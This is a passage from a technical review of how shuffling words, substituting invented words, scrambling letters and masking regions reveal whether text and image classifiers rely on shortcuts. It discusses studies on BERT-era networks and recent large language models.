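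With n = 2, "Jon speaks but Bob does not" splits into the runs "Jon speaks", "but Bob" and "does not". Swapping the names would give "Bob speaks", "but Jon" and "does not". Because these two sets differ, the original runs still show that Jon is the one who speaks, whatever their order. A shuffled sentence such as "does not but Bob Jon speaks" may look like nonsense, but a classifier could still label the hypothesis correctly.

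How easily a classifier can tell the two premises apart depends heavily on where the sentence is cut. If the sentence began with "Today", the runs would be "Today Jon", "speaks but", "Bob does" and "not", and neither name would share a run with "speaks". The two premises would still give different collections of runs, but the difference would be harder for a classifier to use.

With n = 3, "Jon speaks but Bob does not" has only two possible orders, the original and "Bob does not Jon speaks but", so half of all random draws leave it unchanged. A tester can redraw until the order differs, but then this sentence always gets the same new order, which a network could learn to undo. It is better to use a smaller n for short sentences or leave them out. A sentence of 21 words has seven runs of three words and 5,040 possible orders, so shuffling rarely leaves it unchanged.

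When n divides the number of words w, the runs keep w − w/n of the w − 1 neighbouring pairs. For 12 words, that is none of the 11 pairs at n = 1, six at n = 2, eight at n = 3 and nine at n = 4, so the largest increase is from n = 1 to n = 2. Puli and colleagues tried all four sizes when they used shuffled sentences to correct other classifiers.

### What survives, and where it is enough

A classifier can still use several properties of a shuffled sentence:

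- **Topic.** A sentence containing "goalkeeper" and "penalty" is about football in any order.
- **Sentiment words.** "Thrilling" usually marks a favourable film review wherever it stands.
- **Negation words.** These predict contradiction in the standard inference datasets.
- **Overlap.** Both words of the hypothesis "Jon speaks" occur in the premise, and shuffling either sentence doesn't change that.

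The properties that survive shuffling are nearly enough for sorting texts by topic, and often enough for judging reviews or matching questions to passages. They are also very useful in web search. *The Role of Complex NLP in Transformers for Text Ranking?* (2022) introduced BOW-BERT, a version of BERT that cannot use word order, and found that order was not critical for re-ranking search results. It concludes that better use of syntax does not explain BERT's advantage as a ranker.

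A word such as "thrilling" is part of what makes a film review favourable, so high accuracy on shuffled text isn't evidence of a shortcut in tasks like sentiment classification. The same is true of high accuracy based on texture in satellite images.

In natural language inference, shuffling the words preserves both nuisances and legitimate evidence. A negation word is a nuisance if it predicts contradiction only because of how people wrote the hypotheses. But if the premise mentions a dog and the hypothesis an animal, the relation between the two words is a legitimate reason to lean towards entailment. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that individual words can carry semantic information that their method doesn't remove. Accuracy above chance on shuffled inference data therefore doesn't come only from nuisances.

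### Shuffled sentences and classifiers built on BERT

Around 2020, several groups tested how much classifiers built on BERT and related models depend on word order. *How effective is BERT without word ordering?* by Hessel and Schofield is one example. The networks are old, but the experiments show what we can and can't conclude from a score on shuffled text.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, trained three networks, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on intact sentences for each of several tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They then ran the trained networks on shuffled sentences, so this is a fixed-model test. They kept only examples that the network had classified correctly, with equal numbers of both labels, and shuffled one sentence in each. Accuracy before shuffling is therefore 100%, and guessing gives 50%. The last column comes from a separate test in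 which they swapped only two random nouns.

| Task | Question for the classifier | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 54.0% | 56.4% | 71.8% |
| RTE | Does the premise entail the hypothesis? | 75.7% | 81.9% | 85.2% | 85.9% |
| QQP | Are the two questions duplicates? | 83.2% | 88.0% | 89.0% | 86.9% |
| MRPC | Do the two sentences mean the same? | 83.9% | 87.1% | 89.4% | 96.5% |
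| SST-2 | Is the film review favourable? | 84.0% | 88.4% | 90.6% | 97.8% |
| QNLI | Does the passage answer the question? | 89.4% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 94.3% |

On every task except the grammar test, the networks kept at least three quarters of their correct answers when every word was out of place. On QQP, a classifier that answered "not a duplicate" whenever a question was shuffled would score 50%, because it would get only the non-duplicates right. To reach 83.2%, the networks must still have called at least 66% of the true duplicates "duplicate" after one question in each pair was shuffled.

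Pham and colleagues then looked for the cues behind these answers. For film reviews, they used LIME, a method that deletes words at random and measures how much the network's confidence falls. They took the reviews that RoBERTa labelled correctly in all five shuffled versions, found the most influential word in each, and looked it up in a dictionary of positive and negative words. The review was always favourable when that word was positive, and unfavourable 94.4% of the time when it was negative.

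They estimate that a single word is enough to classify at least 60% of the reviews in the SST-2 test data. This seems higher than their measurements support. The reviews they examined made up about 65% of the data, and the dictionary contained the influential word for only 57% of those, or about 37% of all reviews. They apparently assumed that the words missing from the dictionary were equally informative.

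The evidence for QNLI is stronger because it comes from an intervention. RoBERTa has 144 *attention heads*, components that pass information between words. Pham and colleagues found 15 heads whose strongest links often joined similar words in the question and the passage, such as "manage" and "managed". Switching off these heads reduced accuracy on intact examples from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads reduced it only to 97.0%. RoBERTa therefore relied heavily on word matching, which does not depend on order. In one example, RoBERTa gave the same answer with 99% confidence after swapping two nouns changed the question to "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?"

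### A headline figure of 98.7%

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, shuffled both the premise and the hypothesis so that no word stayed in its original position. They trained networks on intact sentences from MultiNLI, made 100 shuffled versions of each test example, and counted how many the network labelled correctly. Of the 720 orders of the sentence about Jon and Bob, 265 move every word. "Bob speaks but Jon does not" isn't one of them, because only the two names move.

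The table compares five networks with a classifier that only counts words. The third column covers examples the network got right before shuffling. The fourth covers examples it got wrong before shuffling but labelled correctly in at least one shuffled version.

| Network | Accuracy on intact examples | Shuffles correct, example right before | Shuffles correct, example wrong before | Examples with at least one correct shuffle |
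|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 90.6% | 70.7% | 38.3% | 98.7% |
| BART-Large | 90.2% | 68.9% | 39.3% | 98.9% |
| DistilBERT | 80.0% | 77.5% | 34.3% | 96.8% |
| BiLSTM | 66.2% | 80.0% | 35.1% | 92.5% |
| InferSent | 65.8% | 84.2% | 35.9% | 90.4% |
| Word counter | – | 100% | 0% | Same as intact accuracy |

In the best-known result, RoBERTa gave the right label to at least one of the 100 shuffled versions for 98.7% of examples. Sinha and colleagues describe this as raising its accuracy from about 90% just by reordering words, but they acknowledge that finding the successful version requires knowing the right label in advance. The figure is also weak evidence about word order, because a program that guessed at random would score 100% on this measure. With three labels, its probability of being wrong 100 times in a row is (2/3)¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero.

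The 70.7% is more informative. Guessing gives about 33%, so RoBERTa was using something that survived the shuffle. But a classifier that ignored order would score 100%, because shuffling can't change its answer. RoBERTa changed its answer in 29% of cases, so order affected it. Combining the columns gives an accuracy of about 67% on a single random shuffle, roughly three quarters of its accuracy on intact examples.

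The two most accurate networks in the table are also the most sensitive to word order. The older InferSent and BiLSTM behave more like bag-of-words models. Better networks of that period therefore used word order more, though they could still do much of the task without it.

Sinha and colleagues also gave 200 shuffled examples to two experts in the task, who labelled 58% and 38% correctly. The researchers conclude that RoBERTa behaves unlike people. The comparison is unfair to the experts, however, because it used only examples that RoBERTa had labelled correctly, which guaranteed RoBERTa a score of 100%. A random sample of shuffled examples would have given a fairer comparison with RoBERTa's 67%.

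### Does the model ignore order, or do the questions not need it?

Two common explanations for high accuracy on shuffled text are that the network makes little use of word order, or that most questions in the test can be answered from the words alone. In the second case, even a network that understood word order perfectly would rarely need it.

There is good evidence that the questions explain much of the result. The same three pretrained networks that were barely affected by shuffling on QNLI fell to chance on CoLA, where the label depends on grammar, so they could use word order when their training task required it. *What BERT is not* (2019) tested BERT on predicting a missing word, without first training it for a classification task. Shuffling the words of the preceding sentence notably lowered accuracy, although BERT still got some items right. BERT could therefore use word order before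 any training on GLUE.

Pham and colleagues also tried to make RoBERTa use word order more. They first trained it to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped, and then trained it on each GLUE task. Its accuracy on shuffled examples fell sharply, for instance from 80.8% to 64.0% on RTE. On intact examples, average accuracy rose by 1 point on RTE and by less than 0.2 points on three other tasks, and fell by 0.3 points on film reviews. If many of the examples had required word order, a network that relied on it more should have gained more.

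Word order seems to matter more for harder questions. Pham and colleagues measure sensitivity to order on a scale where 0 means shuffling changes nothing and 1 means accuracy falls to chance. With n = 1, the five GLUE tasks other than CoLA scored between 0.21 and 0.49. ANLI, a set of inference questions designed to be difficult for such networks, scored 0.63.

The questions are only part of the explanation. Swapping two nouns often changes a sentence's meaning while leaving its grammar intact, yet the networks kept 87% of their answers on duplicate questions and 94% on QNLI. A favourable film review usually stays favourable after a swap, but the question about Apollo and Phillips takes on a different meaning. Pham and colleagues also found that networks often labelled a question and its shuffled copy as duplicates.

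The two readings are compatible, since training on questions that rarely need word order does little to teach a network to use it. A network might also use order only when the words alone don't determine the answer. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters* (2022) makes this claim about subjects and objects. The words alone are enough to identify the subject of "The dog chewed the bone", but not of "Jon hit Bob".

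Training can also make a network react to shuffling without changing how it handles normal sentences. Sinha and colleagues retrained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled examples. The share of MultiNLI examples with at least one shuffled version that it labelled correctly fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on intact examples stayed at about 91%. A network that gave every shuffled example the same label would also score about a third, so RoBERTa had probably learned to recognise shuffled text and stop distinguishing between labels for it. This doesn't show that it used word order to label intact examples.

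### Can a model put the words back in order?

Both readings assume that a network which answers correctly on shuffled text didn't need the original word order. But a strong language model might restore the order, or at least the meaning, and then answer. Its accuracy would stay high even if it depended entirely on order. The same problem arises with large shuffled image patches, but words are easier to reassemble because many collections of words form only one plausible sentence.

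According to Pham and colleagues, Mollica and colleagues (2020) found that scrambled sentences produced as strong a response in people as intact ones, as long as closely related words stayed near each other. Shuffling 2-grams or 3-grams often meets this condition.

Sinha and colleagues recorded which parts of speech usually stand near each word in the training data. The three transformer networks, RoBERTa, BART and DistilBERT, were more often right about shuffled sentences in which words had typical neighbours. The older designs showed no such tendency. Sinha and colleagues suggest that transformers may partly rebuild the sentence from what they have learned about each word's usual surroundings. This evidence is only a correlation, though, and sentences with typical neighbours may be easier for other reasons. Ou, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *On the Role of Pre-trained Language Models in Word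 Ordering*, tested the ability directly by giving BART unordered words to arrange. They found BART effective at this task and attribute its success to its knowledge of grammatical links between words.

### Restoring four-character expressions

A model's attempt to unscramble a sentence is hard to score because several word orders may be acceptable. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, avoided this problem by using four-character fixed expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with one conventional order. Their test, OrderProbe, contains 3,543 expressions. They removed any expression whose characters could also form another one, and scrambled each remaining expression into all 23 other orders. The model had to give the original expression and explain its meaning.

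They tested twelve large language models, accessing the commercial ones between October 2025 and January 2026. The table shows how often seven of the twelve restored the exact order, with and without an instruction to write out their reasoning first. Picking an order at random would succeed about 4% of the time.

| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 31.1% | 31.5% |
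| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.1% | 62.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 15.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.2% | 24.4% |

People restored between 46.5% and 88.6% of the same inputs, depending on the script. The models averaged 25.2% on Simplified Chinese but only 5.7% on Korean. Chinese characters usually have their own meanings, while Korean syllables often don't, so the models appear to use the meanings of the pieces to work out their order. English words also have their own meanings, which suggests that English results would be closer to the Chinese ones than the Korean ones.

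A model doesn't need the exact order of the characters to answer a question, so these results weaken the objection less than they seem to, even though most models failed to restore even four characters most of the time. Kang and colleagues found that models often explained an expression correctly and still gave its characters in the wrong order. Given the characters for "city", "topple", "state" and "topple", one DeepSeek model explained that the expression describes a very beautiful woman, its conventional meaning. Qwen-3-8B gave the literal reading, about a city or country falling. A classifier needs only the meaning, so the rates in the table understate how much of it models can recover.

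However, a fixed expression is easier to understand from its parts than an ordinary sentence. The four characters may identify an expression the model has memorised, but no memorised entry shows whether Jon or Bob spoke in an ordinary sentence. Kang and colleagues tried to control for memory by inventing expressions and assigning each a correct order. Models did slightly worse on these, but this is weak evidence about reconstruction because an invented expression may contain little to show which order the researchers chose.

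The choice of models also limits the conclusion, since several are small or old and stronger ones have appeared since January 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 20.1% to 62.2% with one line of reasoning, which suggests that the ability depends heavily on how the model is run. Testers should therefore report whether a model could reason before answering, and shouldn't assume that a model that fails on a shuffle in one setting will also fail in another.

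### Restoring whole sentences

Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to restore order to altered English sentences without having learned normal English first. They started with copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, that other researchers had trained only on altered text. They then trained each copy on 100,000 pairs of altered and original sentences.

When all tokens were in random order, the model exactly restored 23% of short sentences from transcribed speech (about 12 tokens on average), but only 1% of sentences from books (about 47 tokens). It also recovered far fewer of the grammatical links between words in the book sentences, scoring 0.14 compared with 0.51 for the short sentences, on a scale where 1 means that all links match the original. Shuffling a long sentence moves linked words much further apart, from about 3 tokens to about 15 in the books.

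Length did not have this effect when Mohammadi and colleagues shuffled tokens within windows of three and kept the windows in order. The model restored 17% of the short sentences and 25% of the long ones. N-gram shuffling does the reverse, keeping each run of n tokens intact and mixing the order of the runs, so the result doesn't show how easily a model could undo a shuffle with n = 3.

The model's reconstructions of fully shuffled text could look like English without matching the original. Mohammadi and colleagues call this output fluent, although it was much harder for another copy of GPT-2 to predict than the original text was. In a classification test, such errors would matter more than a plain failure, because a model that restores a plausible but wrong sentence may give a confident answer based on content that wasn't in the original.

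The 1% on long sentences may understate what a current model can do. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and these copies had not learned normal English before the restoration training. Even so, they learned part of the skill from 100,000 examples. A large model that already knows English starts with much more information about which word orders are plausible.

Knowing which orders are plausible doesn't always reveal the original order, which gives testers a way round the objection. Given the words "dog", "man", "bites" and "the" twice, a model can guess that the dog bites the man and will usually be right, but it will be wrong whenever the original had the man biting the dog. When the words of "Jon speaks but Bob does not" are shuffled, neither man is the more plausible speaker, so even a perfect model can only guess.

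A tester can therefore build pairs of premises that use the same words in two sensible orders and have opposite labels for the same hypothesis. As with the visual anagrams, a model that ignores order can't get both members of a pair right. This test needs no shuffling, but somebody has to write the pairs, because few sentences in existing datasets can be reordered this way.

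## Replacing words and scrambling letters

Shuffling a sentence changes the order of its words but leaves each word's own sense intact. Three other procedures change the words themselves:

- *Jabberwocky text* replaces the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) with invented ones. It keeps the word order, the grammatical endings and function words such as "the" and "into". The name comes from Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.
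- *Frequency-matched random words* replace every word with a random draw from the text's word-frequency distribution, so a word that makes up 5% of the text has a 5% chance at each draw.
- *Letter scrambling* reorders the letters inside each word.

The table shows one sentence under all three corruptions. The Jabberwocky version comes from Lupyan and Yang (2026), *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*.

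| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| None | A boy walked into a store to buy some gum |
| Jabberwocky | A throse clirsed into a ghoathe to glarn some scrill |
| Random words | to a gum a into some a walked boy to |
| Letters scrambled, first and last kept | A boy wlaekd itno a sotre to buy smoe gum |
| All letters scrambled | A oyb kdewla tnio a retos ot ybu meos mug |

The random draw left out "store" and "buy" and included "a" three times. In the last row, "gum" has become a different word.

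| Property | Jabberwocky | Random words | Letter scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order and grammar | Kept | Lost | Kept, if the reader recognises the words |
| Word frequencies | Kept for function words | Kept on average | Kept, unless two words become the same |
| Word length and letter counts | Lost, unless the tester matches them | Kept on average over the text | Kept exactly |
| Sense of the content words | Lost, except what the context reveals | Kept for each word drawn, but some words disappear | Hidden by the spelling |

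### Choosing the replacement words

A Jabberwocky text can use the same invented word each time the original word occurs, as Lupyan and Yang's does, or a new one each time. The choice matters a great deal in natural language inference. If the replacements are consistent, "A throse glarns but a scrill does not" still entails "A throse glarns", and a classifier can work out the label without knowing what the invented words mean. Consistent Jabberwocky text keeps much of the semantic evidence that word shuffling destroys, but removes evidence that depends on word meanings, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. High accuracy on it isn't a sign of a shortcut, but a shortcut is still possible because negation words may also be left unchanged. The tester has to check the list of unchanged words, which might include "no" but not "nobody".

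*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses a program to replace words with invented ones that have the same length and similar letter patterns. It also includes shuffled lists of only content words, either all real or all invented. Comparing these lists with the ordinary and Jabberwocky sentences separates the effect of word meaning from that of sentence structure.

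*Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that needs no invented words. It swaps real content words that have the same detailed grammatical tag, so a singular noun always replaces a singular noun. The input then contains only familiar words, but the sentence takes on a new, usually absurd meaning. This would be a problem for a test on film reviews, because "thrilling" could be swapped in from another review and change the classifier's answer.

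### Jabberwocky text and syntactic probes

In 2021, researchers used Jabberwocky text to question a popular result about BERT and similar networks. Probes trained on the networks' internal activations had recovered the grammatical structure of sentences, which seemed to show that the networks had learned grammar. But a probe might also use word meanings to identify "dog" as the subject of "chewed" and "bone" as its object.

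*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) trained two probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on sentences with invented words. Both probes predicted how many grammatical links separate each pair of words. In "The dog chewed the bone", for example, "dog" and "bone" are two links apart because each is linked to "chewed".

The first probe was scored by the percentage of links it identified correctly, which fell by an average of 15.4 points on Jabberwocky sentences across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. With BERT, it still scored 20.4 points higher than a probe trained on single-word vectors and word positions. The second probe was scored by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. On Jabberwocky sentences, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignored the words fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and GPT-2 dropped below the baseline.

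The probes probably used meaning as well as grammar. But this was a version of the fixed-model test, and the unfamiliar words could have lowered the scores for other reasons. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell make no claim about how much grammar the networks know. They say a fair test would also train the probes on Jabberwocky sentences, but they had too few invented words to do this.

More recent evidence suggests that language models can process grammar without familiar words. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hierarchical grammars, like those of natural languages, with grammars whose rules depend on the linear order of words. Replacing all the words with invented ones narrowed the performance gap between the two kinds, but the gap remained in every model. The neurons that mattered for these "Jabberwocky" sentences overlapped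 substantially with those that mattered for English.

### Recovering meaning from invented words

Jabberwocky text is meant to remove the meaning of content words, but large language models can recover a surprising amount of it from long passages. Lupyan and Yang made Jabberwocky versions of 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction, each about 557 tokens long, and asked GPT-5.1 to translate them into normal English. They compared each translation with the original using an embedding model, which converts texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers. The average similarity was 0.59, compared with 0.43 between the translations and other passages of the same genre. Genre and general style therefore explain much of the similarity, but not all of it.

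Memorization explains some of the best results, but not all of them. A passage from *Great Expectations* scored 0.99, and the model perfectly recovered only texts it had seen in training. But one unpublished student essay scored 0.92. In nine pairs of passages on matched topics, the familiar texts averaged 0.69 and the unpublished essays 0.61, a difference too small to be reliable with so few pairs.

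In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced words in a sports article with invented ones on the day it appeared, so the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not have seen it in training. The model translated one player's statistics, "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs", as "had 88 receptions for 884 yards". The numbers and the sentence pattern suggest American football, which narrows the possible meanings of the other invented words.

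The errors in the same translation matter more for testing classifiers. The model named the wrong teams and changed seven years of "relative mediocrity" to "steady growth". These errors would not hurt a topic classifier, but they could mislead one that judges whether the article is favourable.

Even the invented words aren't always necessary. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also describe a passage about American federal law with every content word replaced by BLANK, from which a model recovered most of the argument. The passage came from a published paper and may have been in the training data, but no model they tried recovered its specific example, hearing-aid labels. This suggests that the models were reconstructing the passage rather than recalling it.

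This ability depends on the length of the text and the type of model. In a single sentence such as "He lorped it on the molp", "lorped" could stand for "put", "laid" or many other verbs, whereas a long passage gives several clues about each word. Lupyan and Yang found that words were easier to translate when they occurred several times, as were passages with more function words. They also found that only models that reason before answering did the task well. Jabberwocky text is therefore a reasonable way to hide word meaning from a small classifier that reads one sentence at a time, but much less reliable with a reasoning model that reads a whole page.

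### Random words with the same frequencies

Frequency-matched random words remove different information depending on where the frequencies come from. If they come from the whole dataset, the new text has that dataset's typical vocabulary but no information about the particular example. If they come from the text itself, the result is close to a word shuffle. A word that occurs k times in a long text is missing from the new version with a probability of about e⁻ᵏ, which is 37% for a word that occurs once, 5% for three times and less than 0.1% for seven. Nearly all the repeated words, which often reveal the topic, therefore remain.

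Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, compared random words with shuffled ones in reasoning traces, the working that a language model writes before its answer. They collected traces from three models on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. They altered each trace, gave it back to the model that wrote it, and added "Thus, the answer is" so that the model had to answer immediately. The table shows the share of correct answers.

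| Trace given to the model | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0% | 91.3% | 88.7% |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| Words shuffled | 77.7% | 62.2% | 89.7% |
| Tokens shuffled | 1.3% | 3.3% | 16.3% |
| Random words | 0.0% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| No trace | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Given traces with their words shuffled, the models scored between 62% and 90%. Given random words instead, they did about as badly as with no trace. The shuffled traces must therefore contain information about the particular problem that the random text lacks.

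The model's task here, though, is to extract an answer from a finished trace, not to classify a text or solve a problem. The trace usually states its answer, often several times, so the model only has to find it. When Chen and colleagues masked every occurrence of the answer in otherwise intact traces, GPT-OSS's score fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. The high scores on shuffled words don't show that a model could reason through a problem with its steps out of order.

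The near-zero scores are also odd. Chen and colleagues describe the random words as draws from "the word-frequency distribution of the reasoning chain", which most naturally means the same trace. But the answer, 70, appears seven times in the trace they print as an example, so a draw from that trace would almost certainly include it, and about as often as before. The random text would then hardly differ from a shuffled trace, and it is hard to see why accuracy would fall from 78% to near zero. The result makes more sense if the frequencies came from many traces pooled together, because numbers from other problems would then crowd out the right one. The contrast is good evidence that the words of the trace matter, but only if the frequencies were pooled, and the description doesn't settle whether they were.

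The contrast is also weaker on other tasks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions with four options each, the models scored 48% to 70% with shuffled words and 22% to 47% with random ones. The random-word scores are well above zero because a model can guess or answer from the question itself. On CodeElo, the model has to write a program, which depends on order in a way that a single number does not. OLMo did worse on this task with shuffled words (0.25%) than with random ones (14.8%).

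### What the tokeniser does to scrambled letters

Shuffling tokens destroyed the traces because it broke up words, and scrambling letters causes a related problem. Most language networks receive each token as a code, not as a series of letters. A network may receive "person" as one token and "peorsn" as a different token or several fragments. The codes don't show that the two strings contain the same letters.

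A person sees "peorsn" as a slightly misspelt word, but for the network the change is closer to replacing the word. To recover the original, the network must have learned which letters its tokens contain, or infer the word from the rest of the sentence. Scrambling also tends to increase the number of tokens, so a drop in accuracy may come partly from the longer and more fragmented input. Invented words also tend to produce more tokens, even when they are the same length as the originals. Testers should report token counts before and after the change.

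Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, used a control that separates letters from context. They scrambled the letters in short news passages and asked models questions about them, then repeated the test with random letters in place of the original ones. Random letters keep the length of each word but give no clue to its identity, so any accuracy that remains comes from the question, the answer options and whatever parts of the passage are still readable. Their score is

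(scrambled − random letters) / (original − random letters)

where each term is an accuracy. With accuracies of 90% on original passages, 80% on scrambled ones and 40% with random letters, the score would be 40/50, or 80%. GPT-4 scored 87.8% with all the letters of every word scrambled, and the other models did much worse. When asked to restore the sentences, GPT-4 also removed 95% of the edit distance, which is the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one text into another. A strong model could therefore already see through letter scrambling in 2023.

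### How much spelling hides

Scrambling removes information only when two words have the same letters. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted such words in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of English. They put letters in alphabetical order instead of shuffling them. This preserves the same information, since every scramble of a word has the same alphabetical form, but is easier to learn because the word always looks the same.

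If the first and last letters stay in place, 1,372 of about 1.1 million different words become identical to another word, as "form" and "from" do. If all the letters move, the number rises to 13,904, or 1.3% of the vocabulary. Sperduti and Moreo conclude that such words are relatively rare. They are a small share of the vocabulary, but when all the letters move they account for roughly a third of the corpus, with about 36 million occurrences, or 2,567 per word on average. They include "who" and "how", and "no" and "on". Making "no" identical to "on" could matter in an inference task where "no" predicts the label.

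Context usually resolves the ambiguity. When Sperduti and Moreo hid one of these words and had BERT choose between the candidates, it picked the right one about 97% of the time in both conditions. But the rest of each sentence was spelled normally, so the test doesn't show what BERT would do with a fully scrambled sentence. A program that always picked the more common candidate would also do well on pairs such as "with" and "whit".

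They then trained three small BERT networks from scratch on Wikipedia, one on clean text and two on alphabetised text, and tested them on GLUE. Both alphabetised versions changed only words of four letters or more, so short function words such as "not" stayed intact. Each network had its own tokeniser, built from the kind of text it was trained on, so common alphabetised words such as "liltte" and "bacesue" became single tokens.

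| Training text | GLUE average | After four times the training | Grammar test (CoLA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.712 | – | 0.195 |
| Inner letters sorted | 0.675 | 0.709 | 0.106 |
| All letters sorted | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.072 |

The small drop in the average shows that a network can learn most of these tasks without normal spelling. A network with its own tokeniser mostly learns new symbols for the same words, much as an image network can adapt to patches that always appear in the same wrong order. The grammar scores fell more, but they were low even for the clean network.

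The smaller differences are harder to interpret. Sorting all the letters loses everything that sorting only the inner letters loses, yet the network trained on fully sorted words did better at first, so ease of learning or chance must have affected the scores. After four times the training, the network with sorted inner letters scored almost as well as the clean one, but the clean network might also have improved with more training.

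### Recovery inside the network

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* tested how five language models with ordinary tokenisers, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters, handle scrambled words. The tasks were science questions, common-sense questions and questions about a passage. Scrambling the inner letters of words did less damage than deleting words or replacing them with function words. But the answer options for the science and common-sense questions were intact, so a correct answer on those tasks doesn't prove that the model recovered the scrambled question.

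To find where recovery happens, the researchers ran a model on a corrupted prompt and replaced some of its activations with those from the clean prompt. In the early layers, the replacements had the most effect at the positions of the corrupted words. In later layers, they had more effect at the intact words, which suggests that the network had by then moved the relevant information there.

The method needs both prompts to have the same number of tokens, so the researchers left out every example in which scrambling changed that number. The spelling results therefore come only from words that kept the same number of tokens when scrambled, and may not hold for words that break into many tokens.

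They also trained a linear probe to predict from the first layer whether the model would answer a corrupted prompt wrongly. Its average AUC was 0.78, where guessing gives 0.5. This average pools prompts with different amounts of corruption, and the model fails more often on heavily corrupted ones, so the probe may partly be measuring how damaged the prompt is rather than whether the model can recover the words.

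## How masking differs from shuffling and filtering

Masking deletes part of an input by its location. For an image, the tester chooses a region and sets every pixel in it to a constant value, such as black. For text, the tester deletes chosen words or a whole sentence. Masking an image region removes everything in it, including colours and texture, but leaves the rest of the image unchanged, including the outlines of any objects there.

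Unlike masking, patch shuffling keeps every part of the image and removes only the relations between parts. A frequency filter acts on the whole image at once. The intensity filter is closer to masking, but it selects pixels by brightness.

The simplest image mask is a square in the centre, which Puli and colleagues use. Nobody has to outline the object, but it must be near the centre of every image. On images 224 pixels wide, their squares range from 112 to 196 pixels. On chest X-rays, squares wider than 154 pixels, which cover more than 47% of the image, block out the heart. The largest square covers 77% and leaves a frame 14 pixels wide.

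### The XOR example

Puli and colleagues construct a toy case in which masking meets the formal definition of a semantic corruption exactly. It has these parts:

- a and b are independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1.
- The label y is a XOR b, which is 1 if the two flips differ and 0 if they match.
- The nuisance z is a positive random number from an exponential distribution with rate log(1 + e^(D(2y−1))), where D varies between settings.
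- The input is the pair x₁ = (2a−1)z and x₂ = (2b−1)z.

Each input is therefore +z if its coin shows 1 and −z if it shows 0. The table shows all four cases for z = 3.

| a | b | Label y | Input | After masking x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (−3, −3) | (0, −3) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (−3, 3) | (0, 3) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (3, −3) | (0, −3) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (3, 3) | (0, 3) |

The semantic feature is whether the two signs differ. After masking, each remaining pair occurs once with label 0 and once with label 1, so the sign of x₂ doesn't help. The general argument has four steps:

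1. Because a is a fair coin, knowing b says nothing about whether a matches it. So b ⫫ y.
2. z depends only on y and on its own randomness, so b is independent of y and z together. It follows that b ⫫ y | z.
3. Once z is known, the masked input T(x) = (0, x₂) adds only the value of b. So T(x) ⫫ y | z, as the definition requires.
4. The size of x₂ is exactly z, so the masked input preserves the nuisance completely, and y ⫫ z | T(x).

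At one point, Puli and colleagues write the last condition as T(x) ⫫ z. This must be a slip, since |x₂| = z.

If D = 2, z averages about 0.47 for label 1 and 7.9 for label 0. A classifier given only x₂ can reach 89% accuracy by predicting 1 whenever |x₂| is below about 1.4. If D = 0, z has no relation to the label and accuracy drops to 50%. If D = −2, the relation reverses and the same rule is right only 11% of the time. A classifier that compares the signs of both inputs is always right in all three settings.

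Shuffling would not work here, because swapping x₁ and x₂ doesn't change whether their signs differ. Masking fails on the earlier example of three numbers, two equal to z and one to −z, because if z is known, the position of −z can be worked out even with the first number hidden. Shuffling suits labels that depend on the order of the parts, while masking suits labels that can't be determined from the visible parts alone.

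### Covering the object or organ

In photographs of skin lesions, the signs of cancer are in the lesion itself. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) describes networks that learned to separate benign from malignant lesions with the lesion hidden, even when the mask also hid its border and diameter. It attributes this result to patterns introduced when the photographs were taken and to general bias in the datasets.

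*CAMEO* (2026) lists three patterns outside the lesion that can help a classifier predict the diagnosis. One diagnosis may appear more often on lighter skin, so the healthy skin around the lesion can predict the label. Some devices darken the corners of the picture. Clinicians also place adhesive rulers beside lesions that worry them, so a ruler correlates with cancer whatever the lesion looks like. Masking the lesion leaves most of this evidence in place.

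The reverse test keeps the lesion and changes the background. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) used images with normalised backgrounds to measure how much the background misleads a classifier. One of its datasets had no lesion outlines, so a segmentation network drew them for all 872 images.

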